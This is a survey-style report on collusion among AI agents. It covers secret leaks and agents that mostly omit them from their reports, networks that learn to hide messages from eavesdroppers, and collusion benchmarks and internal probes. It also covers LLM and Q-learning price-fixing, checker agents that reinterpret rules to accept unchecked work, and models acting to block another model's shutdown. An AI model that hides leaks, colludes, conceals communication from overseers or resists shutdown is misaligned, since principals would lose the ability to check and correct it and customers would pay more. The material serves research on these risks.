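The nine models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash, GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-6.1-Sol, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request from the swarm in 50 trials. This is a good result, but a model that gave in 6% of the time would have about a 5% chance of refusing in all 50. Most of the leaked secrets came from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3. Gemini and Claude have no complete scores because their providers' content filters cut their trials short. HeadTopics also reports that the Claude model refused to take part in the task.

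TechRadar concludes that cheaper models leak more. Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, thinks it matters more that the leaking models have open weights, which anyone can download, and says that such models "will always be harder to control". The experiment tested too few models to separate these explanations. GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 per million input tokens, not much less than GPT-6.1-Sol at $2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.30. The models also come from different developers, who may have trained them differently to resist such requests. A firm choosing a model would need to know how often each one leaks under the firm's own instructions.

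The agents' behaviour afterwards is at least as important. A firm can cancel a stolen token and issue a new one, but only if it knows about the theft. Of the 43 agents that gave up the token, 8 told their users without being asked. All 43 admitted it when someone asked them directly. The pattern was similar for the script: 15 of 117 agents volunteered that they had run it, and 109 admitted it when asked. (These counts must include runs outside the 181 trials, since 15% of 181 is only about 27.)

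Most of the agents left the leak out of their reports, but hardly any denied it. Omission is a much easier problem than lying, because a principal can ask about leaks with almost no effort. In this experiment, a principal that asked after every job would have heard of all the lost tokens, compared with 19% if it had waited for agents to confess. Asking might work less well if developers trained agents in a way that penalised each admission, because agents could then learn to deny leaks.

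AI agents can also leak secrets when nobody is trying to get them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the developer's permission before it runs a command. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, a security company, found 104,185 public copies of this file on the code-sharing site GitHub, containing 2,539 secrets. One was the owner password for a database of medical records. Claude Code has a safeguard to keep the file out of public projects, but it doesn't cover every case, such as a copy of the project on another machine. Claude had co-written the change that added the file in 539 of the 1,105 projects that exposed real secrets.

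These leaks involved no trade or pressure, so an agent that can resist a swarm may still leak a password. De Lucena's advice to assume that outsiders can get at anything the agent can see, and to keep secrets somewhere else, applies in both cases. A separate program can hold the token and use it on the agent's behalf, so that the agent can't post it.

### Secrets that an agent has to know

This solution doesn't work for every secret. To bargain, trading agent A needs some idea of the most its principal will pay, and it can reveal this limit without stating it.

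Suppose B knows that A's limit is between $0 and $16, and that A buys at any price up to its limit. On day one B asks for $8. If A buys, B asks for $12 the next day, and if A refuses, B asks for $4. Each answer halves the range, so after four days B knows the limit to within $1 and can charge nearly the full limit from then on. A buyer who shows that it can afford more gets worse terms later, which economists call the *ratchet effect*.

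To protect its limit, A has to refuse some profitable offers. If its limit is $14, refusing the first offer costs it $6 that day. This pays off only if A expects enough later trades at a lower price, so keeping a secret, like keeping a bargain, requires a high enough δ. If B suspects that A is bluffing, B will learn less from A's refusals and may not lower its price at all. A test like AE Studio's, which checks whether an agent posts a string of characters, would miss a secret leaked through the agent's responses to offers.

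### Two networks that learned to encrypt

Concealment requires at least two agents that understand each other better than an observer understands them. The Southampton programs recognized each other by coded opening moves, but people had designed the code. Abadi and Andersen (2016) asked in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* whether neural networks could learn a code by themselves.

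The experiment used three small neural networks, named Alice, Bob and Eve by cryptographers' convention. Alice received a random message and a random *key*, both strings of bits (zeros and ones), and produced a coded version of the message. Bob received the coded version and the key, and was trained to recover the message. Eve, the eavesdropper, was trained to recover it from the coded version alone. The training did not specify what kind of code to use.

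Each network learned by reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how badly it is doing. Eve's loss was the number of bits she got wrong. Alice and Bob shared a loss with two parts: the number of bits Bob got wrong, and a penalty that depended on Eve. For messages of N bits, of which Eve gets E wrong, the penalty is

(N/2 − E)² / (N/2)².

With 16-bit messages, the penalty is 0 if Eve gets 8 bits wrong, 1/4 if she gets 4 or 12 wrong, and 1 if she gets none or all of them wrong. Alice and Bob are penalised when Eve gets everything wrong because an eavesdropper who is always wrong can flip every bit and read the message perfectly. The penalty is lowest at 8 wrong bits because an eavesdropper who knows nothing about the message can only guess, and on average gets half the bits wrong.

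The researchers trained the two sides in turn, so Eve kept improving against the current code and Alice and Bob kept changing it. Some runs failed, but in the successful ones Bob recovered the messages almost perfectly, while Eve did only slightly better than guessing. A code that defeats one eavesdropper might not defeat another, so the researchers also stopped training Alice and Bob and trained new Eves from scratch against the finished code. In a further experiment, the networks learned to protect only the part of a message that was meant to be kept from Eve.

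These results don't prove that the encryption was secure. A cipher is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can learn anything useful, whatever method they use. Eve was one kind of small network with one method of learning, and a human codebreaker could have tried many other methods. Cryptographers would also consider a code broken if an eavesdropper could reliably do even slightly better than chance.

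The task was also easy, because a simple, perfect code exists when the key is random, as long as the message and never reused. This code, the *one-time pad*, flips each bit of the message wherever the key has a one. Every possible message is then equally consistent with what Eve sees, so she learns nothing, however clever she is. The networks found only an approximate solution, although this exact one has been known for about a century.

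The more important limit for interacting agents is that Alice and Bob shared a key from the start and were trained with a loss that rewarded them for keeping Eve from reading their messages. The experiment shows that networks can learn to hide their messages when trained to, but it provides no evidence that agents will do so when their task doesn't call for it.

More recently, the company behind Emergence World 2, a simulation populated by AI agents, reported that its agents developed language that people find hard to read. This is a company's account of its own product, so it needs independent confirmation. Even if it is accurate, hard-to-read language is not necessarily secret. Groups that work together closely tend to develop abbreviations, and agents that are charged for each word have a good reason to do so. A better test would be to give a different model the full record and see whether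 it could explain what the messages meant and predict what the agents did next. If it could, the agents were probably just being brief.

### Measuring collusion by what agents do

Agents may have plans that can't be detected by reading their messages, so *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares what the agents do with what the group could have achieved. The agents share a task, such as assigning software jobs or transferring patients between hospitals. Each agent controls some of the decisions, and a formula scores the combined result. The agents discuss the task over several rounds and then choose their actions once, which makes it easier to tell whose choices caused a loss.

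Let F be the group's score. A group of at least two agents is *Δ-collusive* if

F(best result) − F(result with the group's actual choices) ≥ Δ.

The difference on the left is called *regret*. Suppose three agents can score 12 points by dividing a day's work well. If two of them privately agree to take only the easy jobs and the score falls to 6, the regret is 6 points. Anyone who knows the scoring formula can calculate it without reading the agents' messages.

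Agents may also be only partly disloyal. Nakamura and colleagues describe such an agent as pursuing

(1 − λ) × F + λ × G,

where G is the pair's hidden goal and λ (lambda) is how much weight it gets. If the easy jobs are worth 10 points to the pair under G and the honest plan is worth nothing, colluding is better for them when 6(1 − λ) + 10λ > 12(1 − λ), or λ > 0.375. So a pair that still cares more about the group than about its own comfort could collude. The agents don't calculate λ themselves. It is a way for an auditor to describe how strongly something has influenced them.

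The researchers tested nineteen models by giving two agents a private channel that the rest of the group couldn't see, with no instruction to misuse it. They measured the agents' actions with a score based on regret, and had another language model rate the conversations for signs of collusion. Most of the models showed some tendency to collude. The two measures often disagreed, which gives four possible results:

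| | Actions harm the group | Actions don't harm the group |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages show a plot** | direct collusion | "collusion on paper" |
| **Messages look innocent** | hidden collusion | no sign of collusion |

In "collusion on paper", agents plan to collude but then often choose harmless actions, perhaps because they coordinate badly or because the plan is impossible to carry out. An overseer who relied on message logs would flag these agents and miss the ones that do harm by colluding without revealing it in their messages.

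"Collusion" is a strong word for some of what the agents did in the private channel, though. In the researchers' example of an unprompted private message, one agent tells another which job it is claiming and suggests that they avoid doing the same work, which is ordinary teamwork. When the researchers prompted a pair to pursue its own goal, however, one agent proposed nudging the others towards the heavy work so that the pair could "keep it light and fun". Private teamwork can lower the group's score too, because the third agent didn't hear the plan and made a poor choice as a result, so regret alone isn't evidence that any agent intended the loss.

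The channel was hidden from the other agents, but the researchers could read all of it. The experiment therefore tests whether agents take advantage of privacy from other agents, and provides much less evidence about whether they could hide a plan from people. The researchers also did not directly measure whether the models detected that they were being tested, and such awareness might have changed their behaviour.

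Outside a designed task, regret is harder to calculate because nobody knows the best possible result. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using the result that the same system produces without collusion instead. A firm could compare this month's performance with last month's, but this would miss collusion that was already happening last month. Results also vary for other reasons, so one day of poor results is weak evidence of collusion.

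### Looking for collusion inside the model

Another approach, used in the 2026 benchmark NARCBench, is to look for signs of collusion in the models' internal activity. This could help detect hidden collusion, because an agent that leaves a plan out of its messages may still have to represent the plan internally to follow it. A study of a small reasoning model by Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube gives this some support, since the model's internal activity often pointed to words that its written reasoning left out.

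The usual tool for this is a *probe*, a simple program that learns to tell two kinds of internal activity apart. Researchers record a model's activity while it colludes and while it works honestly, label the recordings, and train the probe on them. But it is hard to know what the probe has learned. If all the collusion examples were about prices, it may have learned to detect talk of prices. Researchers have to test it on quite different kinds of collusion before anyone can rely on it. The labels also have to be correct, which is hardest to ensure when the agents hide what they are doing.

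When collusion is rare, most of even a good probe's alarms can be false. Suppose that 1 in 100 groups of agents colludes, and that a probe flags 90% of the colluding groups and 5% of the honest ones. Among 10,000 groups, it flags 90 that are colluding and 495 that aren't, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. The alarms would still help in deciding which groups to investigate, particularly if the investigator then checks whether the groups' actions harmed anyone, but they would be a poor basis for shutting agents down automatically.

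A probe also needs access to the model's internal activity. The developer of a closed model has that access, and so does a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. But collusion takes at least two agents, and if A and B work for different firms, A's principal can usually probe only A.

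## Do pricing and trading agents learn to collude?

If agents A and B set prices for two competing shops instead of swapping data for computing time, their cooperation comes at the customers' expense.

### Price-fixing as a repeated dilemma

Suppose shops A and B each choose a high or a low price every morning. The table gives each shop's profit for the day, with A's first.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
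|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| **A prices low** | 15, 2 | 5, 5 |

Whatever B charges, A earns more that day by pricing low, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with T, R, P and S at 15, 10, 5 and 2. If both agents play grim trigger, high prices can last when

δ ≥ (15 − 10) / (15 − 5) = 0.5,

which is the same threshold as for the swap. Mutual tit-for-tat needs a δ of at least 0.625. Shops that change prices daily and expect to trade for years have a δ close to 1, so impatience seldom prevents collusion. The harder part is settling on a high price without discussing it and noticing when the other shop undercuts it. Axelrod's advice to be nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear would suit a member of a cartel very well.

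### Q-learners that learned to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether Q-learners would reach high prices without instructions to do so. Two firms each sold their own version of a product that cost 1 to make. If they charged p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who bought from the first firm was

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

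The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. A firm that raises its price therefore loses some customers but not all.

In the one-round equilibrium, which economists use as the competitive benchmark, both firms charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. At the monopoly price, 27% of customers buy nothing, compared with 6% at the competitive price, and buyers lose about $1.70 for every extra dollar the firms earn.

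The programs could choose from 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. They remembered only the last round's two prices, so each program's table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95, far above the grim-trigger threshold of about 0.4.

Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the *profit gain*:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

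The gain is 0% if the firms earn what they would under competition and 100% if they earn as much as a monopolist. In the two-shop example, average profits of 8 would be a gain of (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 60%. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. They then closely studied one combination, which had a gain of 85%.

High profits alone don't show why neither program undercut the other. To find out, the researchers waited until the programs had finished learning, forced one of them to cut its price for a single round, and then let it follow its own policy again. The other program retaliated in the next round. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped its price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back gradually, and the punishment usually ended within five to seven rounds. The price cut was unprofitable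 more than 95% of the time, costing the program that made it 3–4% of its discounted profits on average.

None of the programs learned grim trigger, since a single price cut made while exploring would have trapped both in a long price war.

### Objections to the Q-learning results

In a typical setting the programs needed 850,000 rounds of training, which is about eight years if firms change their prices every five minutes. Prices started to rise much earlier, though, and firms could train their programs in a simulation first. To test how well such training would carry over, Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the programs had learned applied only to their old partner. The gain then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. That might still mean tens of thousands of rounds, which is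 slow for a shop but not for a financial market, where programs can trade millions of times in a few days.

A more basic objection is that the programs may have failed to learn how to compete. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learners restricted output even more when they had no memory and ignored the future, although such programs cannot threaten rivals. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews later work that strengthens this objection. Abada and Lambin showed, as did den Boer and colleagues, that too little exploration can produce prices that look collusive. Asker and colleagues showed that the outcome also depends on whether a program learns from what it would have earned at other prices.

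Calvano and colleagues had anticipated some of this. When they lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and rounding prices to the nearest of the 15 options could account for up to 12 of those percentage points. Programs without memory also made only modest gains. In about half of the sessions with the chosen settings, each program was playing a best reply to the other, and on average a program could have raised its profits only 0.2% by changing its policy. Together with the punishments, this is good evidence that these particular programs colluded, but much weaker evidence about programs that learn differently.

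The last objection is that both firms used the same algorithm, and Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that programs of the same kind might coordinate more easily. Collusion survived other differences between the firms fairly well, with a profit gain of 71% when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's. Adding firms reduced the gain to 64% with three and 56% with four. The gain also fell below 60% when a firm entered and left the market at random, and in that case price cuts were often profitable.

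### Language models that set prices

A language model doesn't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, and wrote plans for itself to read on its next turn. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

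The researchers ran two prompts 21 times each. In both, they told the agent to maximise long-run profit. In the first, they added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability", and in the second, they reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were clearly higher with the first, which brought profits close to a monopolist's.

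With the second prompt, prices averaged 1.69 and the profit gain was about 55%. Fish and colleagues then changed that prompt to say that earlier profits are better than later ones, which should make collusion harder. Prices hardly moved, and the agents mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. The researchers speculate that even a reminder to care less about the future made the model think about the future more.

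To test whether worries about price wars affected prices, the researchers restarted the runs from an early round and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. This is better evidence that the worries affected prices than the agents' explanations alone, but the researchers also erased the agents' other notes, which may have contributed to the changes.

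There is less evidence of actual punishment. With the first prompt, if one agent lowered its price by 10 cents, the other's next price tended to be about 1 cent lower. With the second prompt, it was only 0.2 cents lower. Calvano's programs retaliated far more strongly, so expecting a price war may have done more to keep GPT-4's prices up than actual retaliation did. When the researchers gave the two agents different prompts, the one reminded about undercutting charged less and earned more.

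The results also appeared with a newer model when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026, using GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. Prices averaged 1.79, and the profit gain was about 43%. A shopkeeper would not learn about this risk by asking the model. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

### Dividing markets and rigging auctions

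Firms can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied this in *Cournot competition*, where firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two copies of the same model each ran a firm that could make two goods. In the main setting, one firm could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and its rival's costs were reversed. The price of each good was 100 minus half its total quantity.

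This is another repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both firms compete in both goods, each earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper good and acts as a monopolist, each earns 1,800. A firm that then enters the other's market can earn 2,000, while its rival falls to 1,200. Grim trigger can therefore sustain this division of the markets at any δ above 0.36.

Lin and colleagues tested six models in games of 50 rounds, a length the models did not know. Many of the models divided the markets, and a few also restricted output enough to harm customers. In one run, two GPT-4.1 agents split the goods completely, which left customers with about 73% of the benefit they would have had under competition, compared with 67% under full monopoly.

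The researchers report that a firm never re-entered a market it had left, and they interpret this as an understanding that re-entry would bring retaliation. The firms could also have been specialising, since each made one good more cheaply. But GPT-4.1 agents still divided the markets when the costs were 49 and 50, so the cost advantage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Forcing one firm to re-enter, as Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut, would show whether the other would retaliate.

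In an auction, bidders can collude against the seller by keeping their bids low. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount, v, to both. In a single round, competition should push both bids up to v and leave no profit. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments each earned 0.115v a round on average, compared with 0.006v for agents told that higher bids win more often. Two colluding bidders could earn at most about 0.5v each, so even the agents told about lower payments colluded only partly.

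*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) uses language models as both buyers and sellers. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices. For example, a bid of $94 and an asking price of $92 lead to a sale at $93. Sellers can send one message a round to all the other sellers. One experiment removes this channel, which allows a comparison between collusion by explicit agreement and any tacit collusion. Groups of sellers built on different models were not always less prone to collude than groups built on a single model.

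### Do different agents collude less?

Competing shops may well use agents from different developers, with different instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such differences one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and the researchers set each agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

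| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner with a fixed policy | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
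| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of the differences weakened collusion, as the theory predicts. A short-sighted seller gains less from future high prices, and a seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably punish a price cut. The difference in model size did not help customers, because the larger model raised prices first and the smaller one followed.

Theory also predicts that more sellers make collusion harder. Suppose N sellers share a monopolist's profit equally, an undercutter takes all of it for one round, and competition then leaves every seller with no profit. Collusion can last only if δ ≥ 1 − 1/N, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five. The three-seller result does not fit this prediction, but the comparison is difficult because competitive prices are usually lower with more sellers, so prices can rise by a larger percentage. In Calvano and colleagues'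 market, the monopoly price is about 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% with four.

Lee studied mixtures of models in that market with four sellers, and ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The sellers used small, cheap models with little or no reasoning: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

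| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, and which models were present seemed to matter more. Gemini always opened at 3.00, above the other models' average, and its price settled highest. Claude always opened at 2.50 and followed its rivals' prices down further. Lee concludes that Gemini made mixed markets more collusive and Claude made them less so, but no effect of mixing remains statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The differences between single-model markets are much clearer.

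Lee also describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues that paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a Cournot market. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Keppo and colleagues found that mixing quite different kinds of program protected best against collusion, so buying language models from several developers may not protect as well.

### High prices without collusion

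GPT-5 Nano set the highest prices in Lee's experiment, although it had hardly ever cooperated in Affonso's games. Its prices drifted up because each seller kept its price close to its rivals' prices and none calculated the most profitable price. Customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged, and the sellers still earned less than they would have under competition. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and described this as a stable cooperative arrangement. They would each have earned about six times as much at 2.05.

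The reason for a high price determines what happens when one seller cuts it:

| Why the price is high | Example | Result of a price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Agents that fixed minimum prices by email in Andon Labs' simulation | Depends on how the others enforce the agreement |
| Tacit collusion | Calvano's Q-learners | Rivals retaliate, so the cut does not pay |
| Poor learning | Q-learners that explored too little | The cut would pay, but the seller has not discovered this |
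| Drift or a bad opening price | GPT-5 Nano and some Gemini markets | The cut would pay, and all the sellers would earn more at a lower price |

Higher costs can also raise every seller's price at once, which is why matching price rises are weak evidence of collusion.

Economists often reserve "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Calvano's programs meet that standard, but Lee's Claude and Gemini agents are harder to classify. In the first 30 rounds, they lowered their prices about half the time when a rival newly undercut them. Later, Claude did so only 18% of the time and Gemini 22%. A rival could often have undercut them without punishment, and DeepSeek earned more than Claude or Gemini when it shared a market with either.

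Keppo and colleagues argue that the cause of high prices matters less to customers, who pay them either way. It does affect the remedy, because a better program may lead a seller with poor software to lower its prices but could make tacit collusion more effective.

### Evidence from real markets

Firms have used pricing software for years. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which over a third of the sellers had automated their prices. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. The faster growth in markups might reflect collusion, or the software may have been better at finding customers who would pay more.

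The most direct evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that, in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This pattern suggests collusion, because software that simply set better prices should also benefit a station that adopted it alone. However, firms choose when to adopt software, and researchers cannot force a price cut at a real petrol station the way Calvano and colleagues did in their simulation.

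Leon Musolff (2022) found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023) showed that prices can rise for all sellers when only some of them have faster pricing technology. A seller has little reason to cut its price if it knows a rival will match the cut almost immediately. Faster software could therefore raise prices even if no program has learned to collude.

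Nobody has comparable evidence for language models, which firms have only recently begun to use for pricing. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Keppo and colleagues say these uses are too new to have produced enough public data. The experiments show that language models can charge high prices in small, simple markets, but nobody knows how much they have raised prices in real markets.

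Collusion can also harm customers through their shopping agents. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of sanctions against collusion in Lin's market, cites work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers, without any agreement, each learn strategies that together exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents.

### What competition law prohibits

Competition law generally requires an agreement, so a firm that uses software to carry out a price-fixing deal breaks the law just as it would without the software. Firms can also collude tacitly, keeping prices high without an agreement. Calvano and colleagues describe the usual approach to tacit collusion as lenient, partly because people find it hard to collude without talking and partly because remedies are hard to design. For example, a court can hardly order a shop to ignore its rival's prices.

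Pricing software that competitors buy from the same supplier falls between these cases. In 2023 the law firm Winston & Strawn warned its clients against adopting a pricing tool on the understanding that competitors would use it too and that it would help stabilise prices. The US Justice Department has sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues say the case targets information sharing, and argue that their results support its reasoning, since prices rose by only 7% when one seller had less data. But they limited only one seller's data, so their results don't show what would happen if a court limited everyone's.

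In 2026, it was still legally unsettled who is responsible when independent agents collude and no person intended it. Agents that agree on prices by email leave a record, though their principals may never have known about the deal, and there is no agreement to find when agents reach high prices without exchanging messages. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's criminal antitrust work, said that year that a company cannot claim to take compliance seriously if nobody there understands its pricing technology, adding that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was urging firms to examine their agents, but his statement doesn't make tacit collusion illegal.

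Calvano and colleagues point out that an authority could demand a copy of a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which it cannot do with a manager. The authority could force a price cut and see whether the program retaliates. To test a language-model agent, investigators would also need the exact prompt, notes and model version, since Fish and colleagues found that changing one sentence in the prompt could alter prices substantially.

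Even if such a test revealed collusion, the authority would have to decide which firm to penalise. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did most to keep prices high but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and attracted more customers. A fine for leading price increases would fall on a firm that gained relatively little, while a fine based on excess profits would fall most heavily on the firm that undercut the others.

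## Do agents side with each other against the people who run them?

Agents that keep prices high harm customers, but their principals may welcome the extra profit. Agents can also collude against their own principals. This matters most when a firm relies on one agent to check another, because if the checker approves everything, the firm will believe its work is sound when nobody has checked it.

### Checkers that stop checking

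Shi, Zhang and Yang studied this arrangement in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (September 2026). Luo, Fu and colleagues describe the experiment in *PROVE* (2026), reanalyse its public records and add their own runs with an open model, Qwen3.6-27B.

Two agents work alongside each other for ten episodes. In each episode, both complete a task, such as analysing code or searching data, and then accept or reject each other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. But a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and the agents' messages can carry only about 1,000 characters per episode. The complete log never arrives, so the rule requires both agents to reject.

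Each verdict that matches the true quality of the work earns both agents 10 points. After every episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts were correct, and each writes itself a private note for later episodes. The Qwen agents solved about 87% of their tasks, so an agent that followed the rule was usually told that its verdict was wrong. Both agents get the same score, and the table gives the average per episode at that success rate.

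| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 17.4 | 10 |
| **A rejects** | 10 | 2.6 |

Accepting adds 7.4 points to both agents' scores whatever the other agent does, so neither can gain by refusing, and this is not a prisoner's dilemma. The conflict is between the agents' reward and their principal's rule, because both agents score lower when either one follows the rule.

Shi and colleagues tested ten models. Across all ten, the agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of the ten-episode sequences. The next table comes from Luo and colleagues' reanalysis of ten sequences per model.

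| Model | Episodes in which both accepted (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83 | 88.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82 | 91.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56 | 82 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 | 84 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 | 86 |

In theory, more capable agents should collude more, because their work is good more often, so a checker that rejects it is told more often that it was wrong. The results loosely fit this: the five models that solved over 88% of their tasks colluded in 77% of episodes on average, compared with 49% for the other five. But Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 31B collude at very different rates despite nearly equal task success, so incentives can't fully explain collusion.

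Removing the temptation would take a drastic change to the reward. Suppose the principal fined an agent x points for accepting faulty work. At 87% accuracy, an agent would earn an average of 8.7 − 0.13x points from its own verdict if it accepted and 1.3 if it rejected. The fine would therefore have to exceed 57 points, while a correct verdict earns only 10. At 95% accuracy it would have to exceed 180. Luo and colleagues prove in general that the necessary penalty grows without limit as the agents become more reliable.

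The agents' private notes show how this change happens. In the first episode, the Qwen agents kept the rule. After hearing that a rejection was wrong, they often wrote a note reinterpreting the rule, for example by deciding that the complete log could only mean sufficient evidence. In the original records, 98 of 100 Qwen agents and all 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote such a note before they first accepted work without the log. Opus agents that had been rejecting work accepted it in the next episode 97% of the time after writing such a note, and never after any other note.

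Accepting unchecked work looks like a habit that each agent learns separately and keeps in its memory, rather than a favour to its partner. Luo and colleagues paired an ordinary Qwen agent with one they had trained to keep the rule. The trained agent rejected its partner's work more than 90% of the time, and a tit-for-tat player would have responded by rejecting the trained agent's work too. The ordinary agent still accepted unchecked work in 69% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also ordinary, a difference small enough to be chance. Luo and colleagues also cite a study by Joshua Cahyono in which colluding agents kept accepting unchecked work after he had removed the incentive and replaced the partner. Shi and colleagues found less collusion when they limited how much of the past the agents could see.

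It is still collusion in the sense used here, because it goes against the principal's instructions. It also did harm, since about one in ten of the ordinary Qwen agents' verdicts approved work that was wrong. But the principal had set a rule and then rewarded the agents for breaking it, and a human inspector would have been under much the same pressure. The experiment shows that agents can defeat a check without caring about each other.

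### Protecting another model from shutdown

The checkers had points to gain, but the models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 working paper by Potter, Song and colleagues from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, had no obvious reward for helping another model. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to another model's shutdown, and all seven took steps to protect that model.

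Critics of earlier shutdown experiments have blamed the prompts. According to a second article in Fortune (2026), Google DeepMind found that the risk of models scheming to preserve *themselves* fell to almost nothing when the prompt no longer stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Dawn Song told the magazine that her team's prompts contained no such language. This answers one objection, but a scenario can suggest a course of action in other ways, such as by drawing attention to the other model and the means of saving it.

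The repeated prisoner's dilemma does little to explain this behaviour. A model that protects another can benefit only if the two meet again and the other helps it in return, and there is no particular reason to expect either. Duke University (2026) offers two other explanations. Models may have picked up human attitudes to loyalty and survival from their training text, or they may be extending their training against causing harm to include deleting a working model.

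These explanations could be separated by testing whether a model also resists deleting other valuable things, such as a database or somebody's unfinished novel. If it resists just as strongly, it is reluctant to destroy things in general and is not taking the side of other models. If it protects models much more, it looks more likely to be taking their side. Either tendency would be a problem for a principal that uses one model to monitor another and may need the monitor to recommend a shutdown.

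### The message board of July 2026

Researchers designed the situations in both experiments. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents began cooperating against their principal's wishes when nobody had set out to study it. These were the OpenAI agents whose secret message board inspired AE Studio's experiment. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

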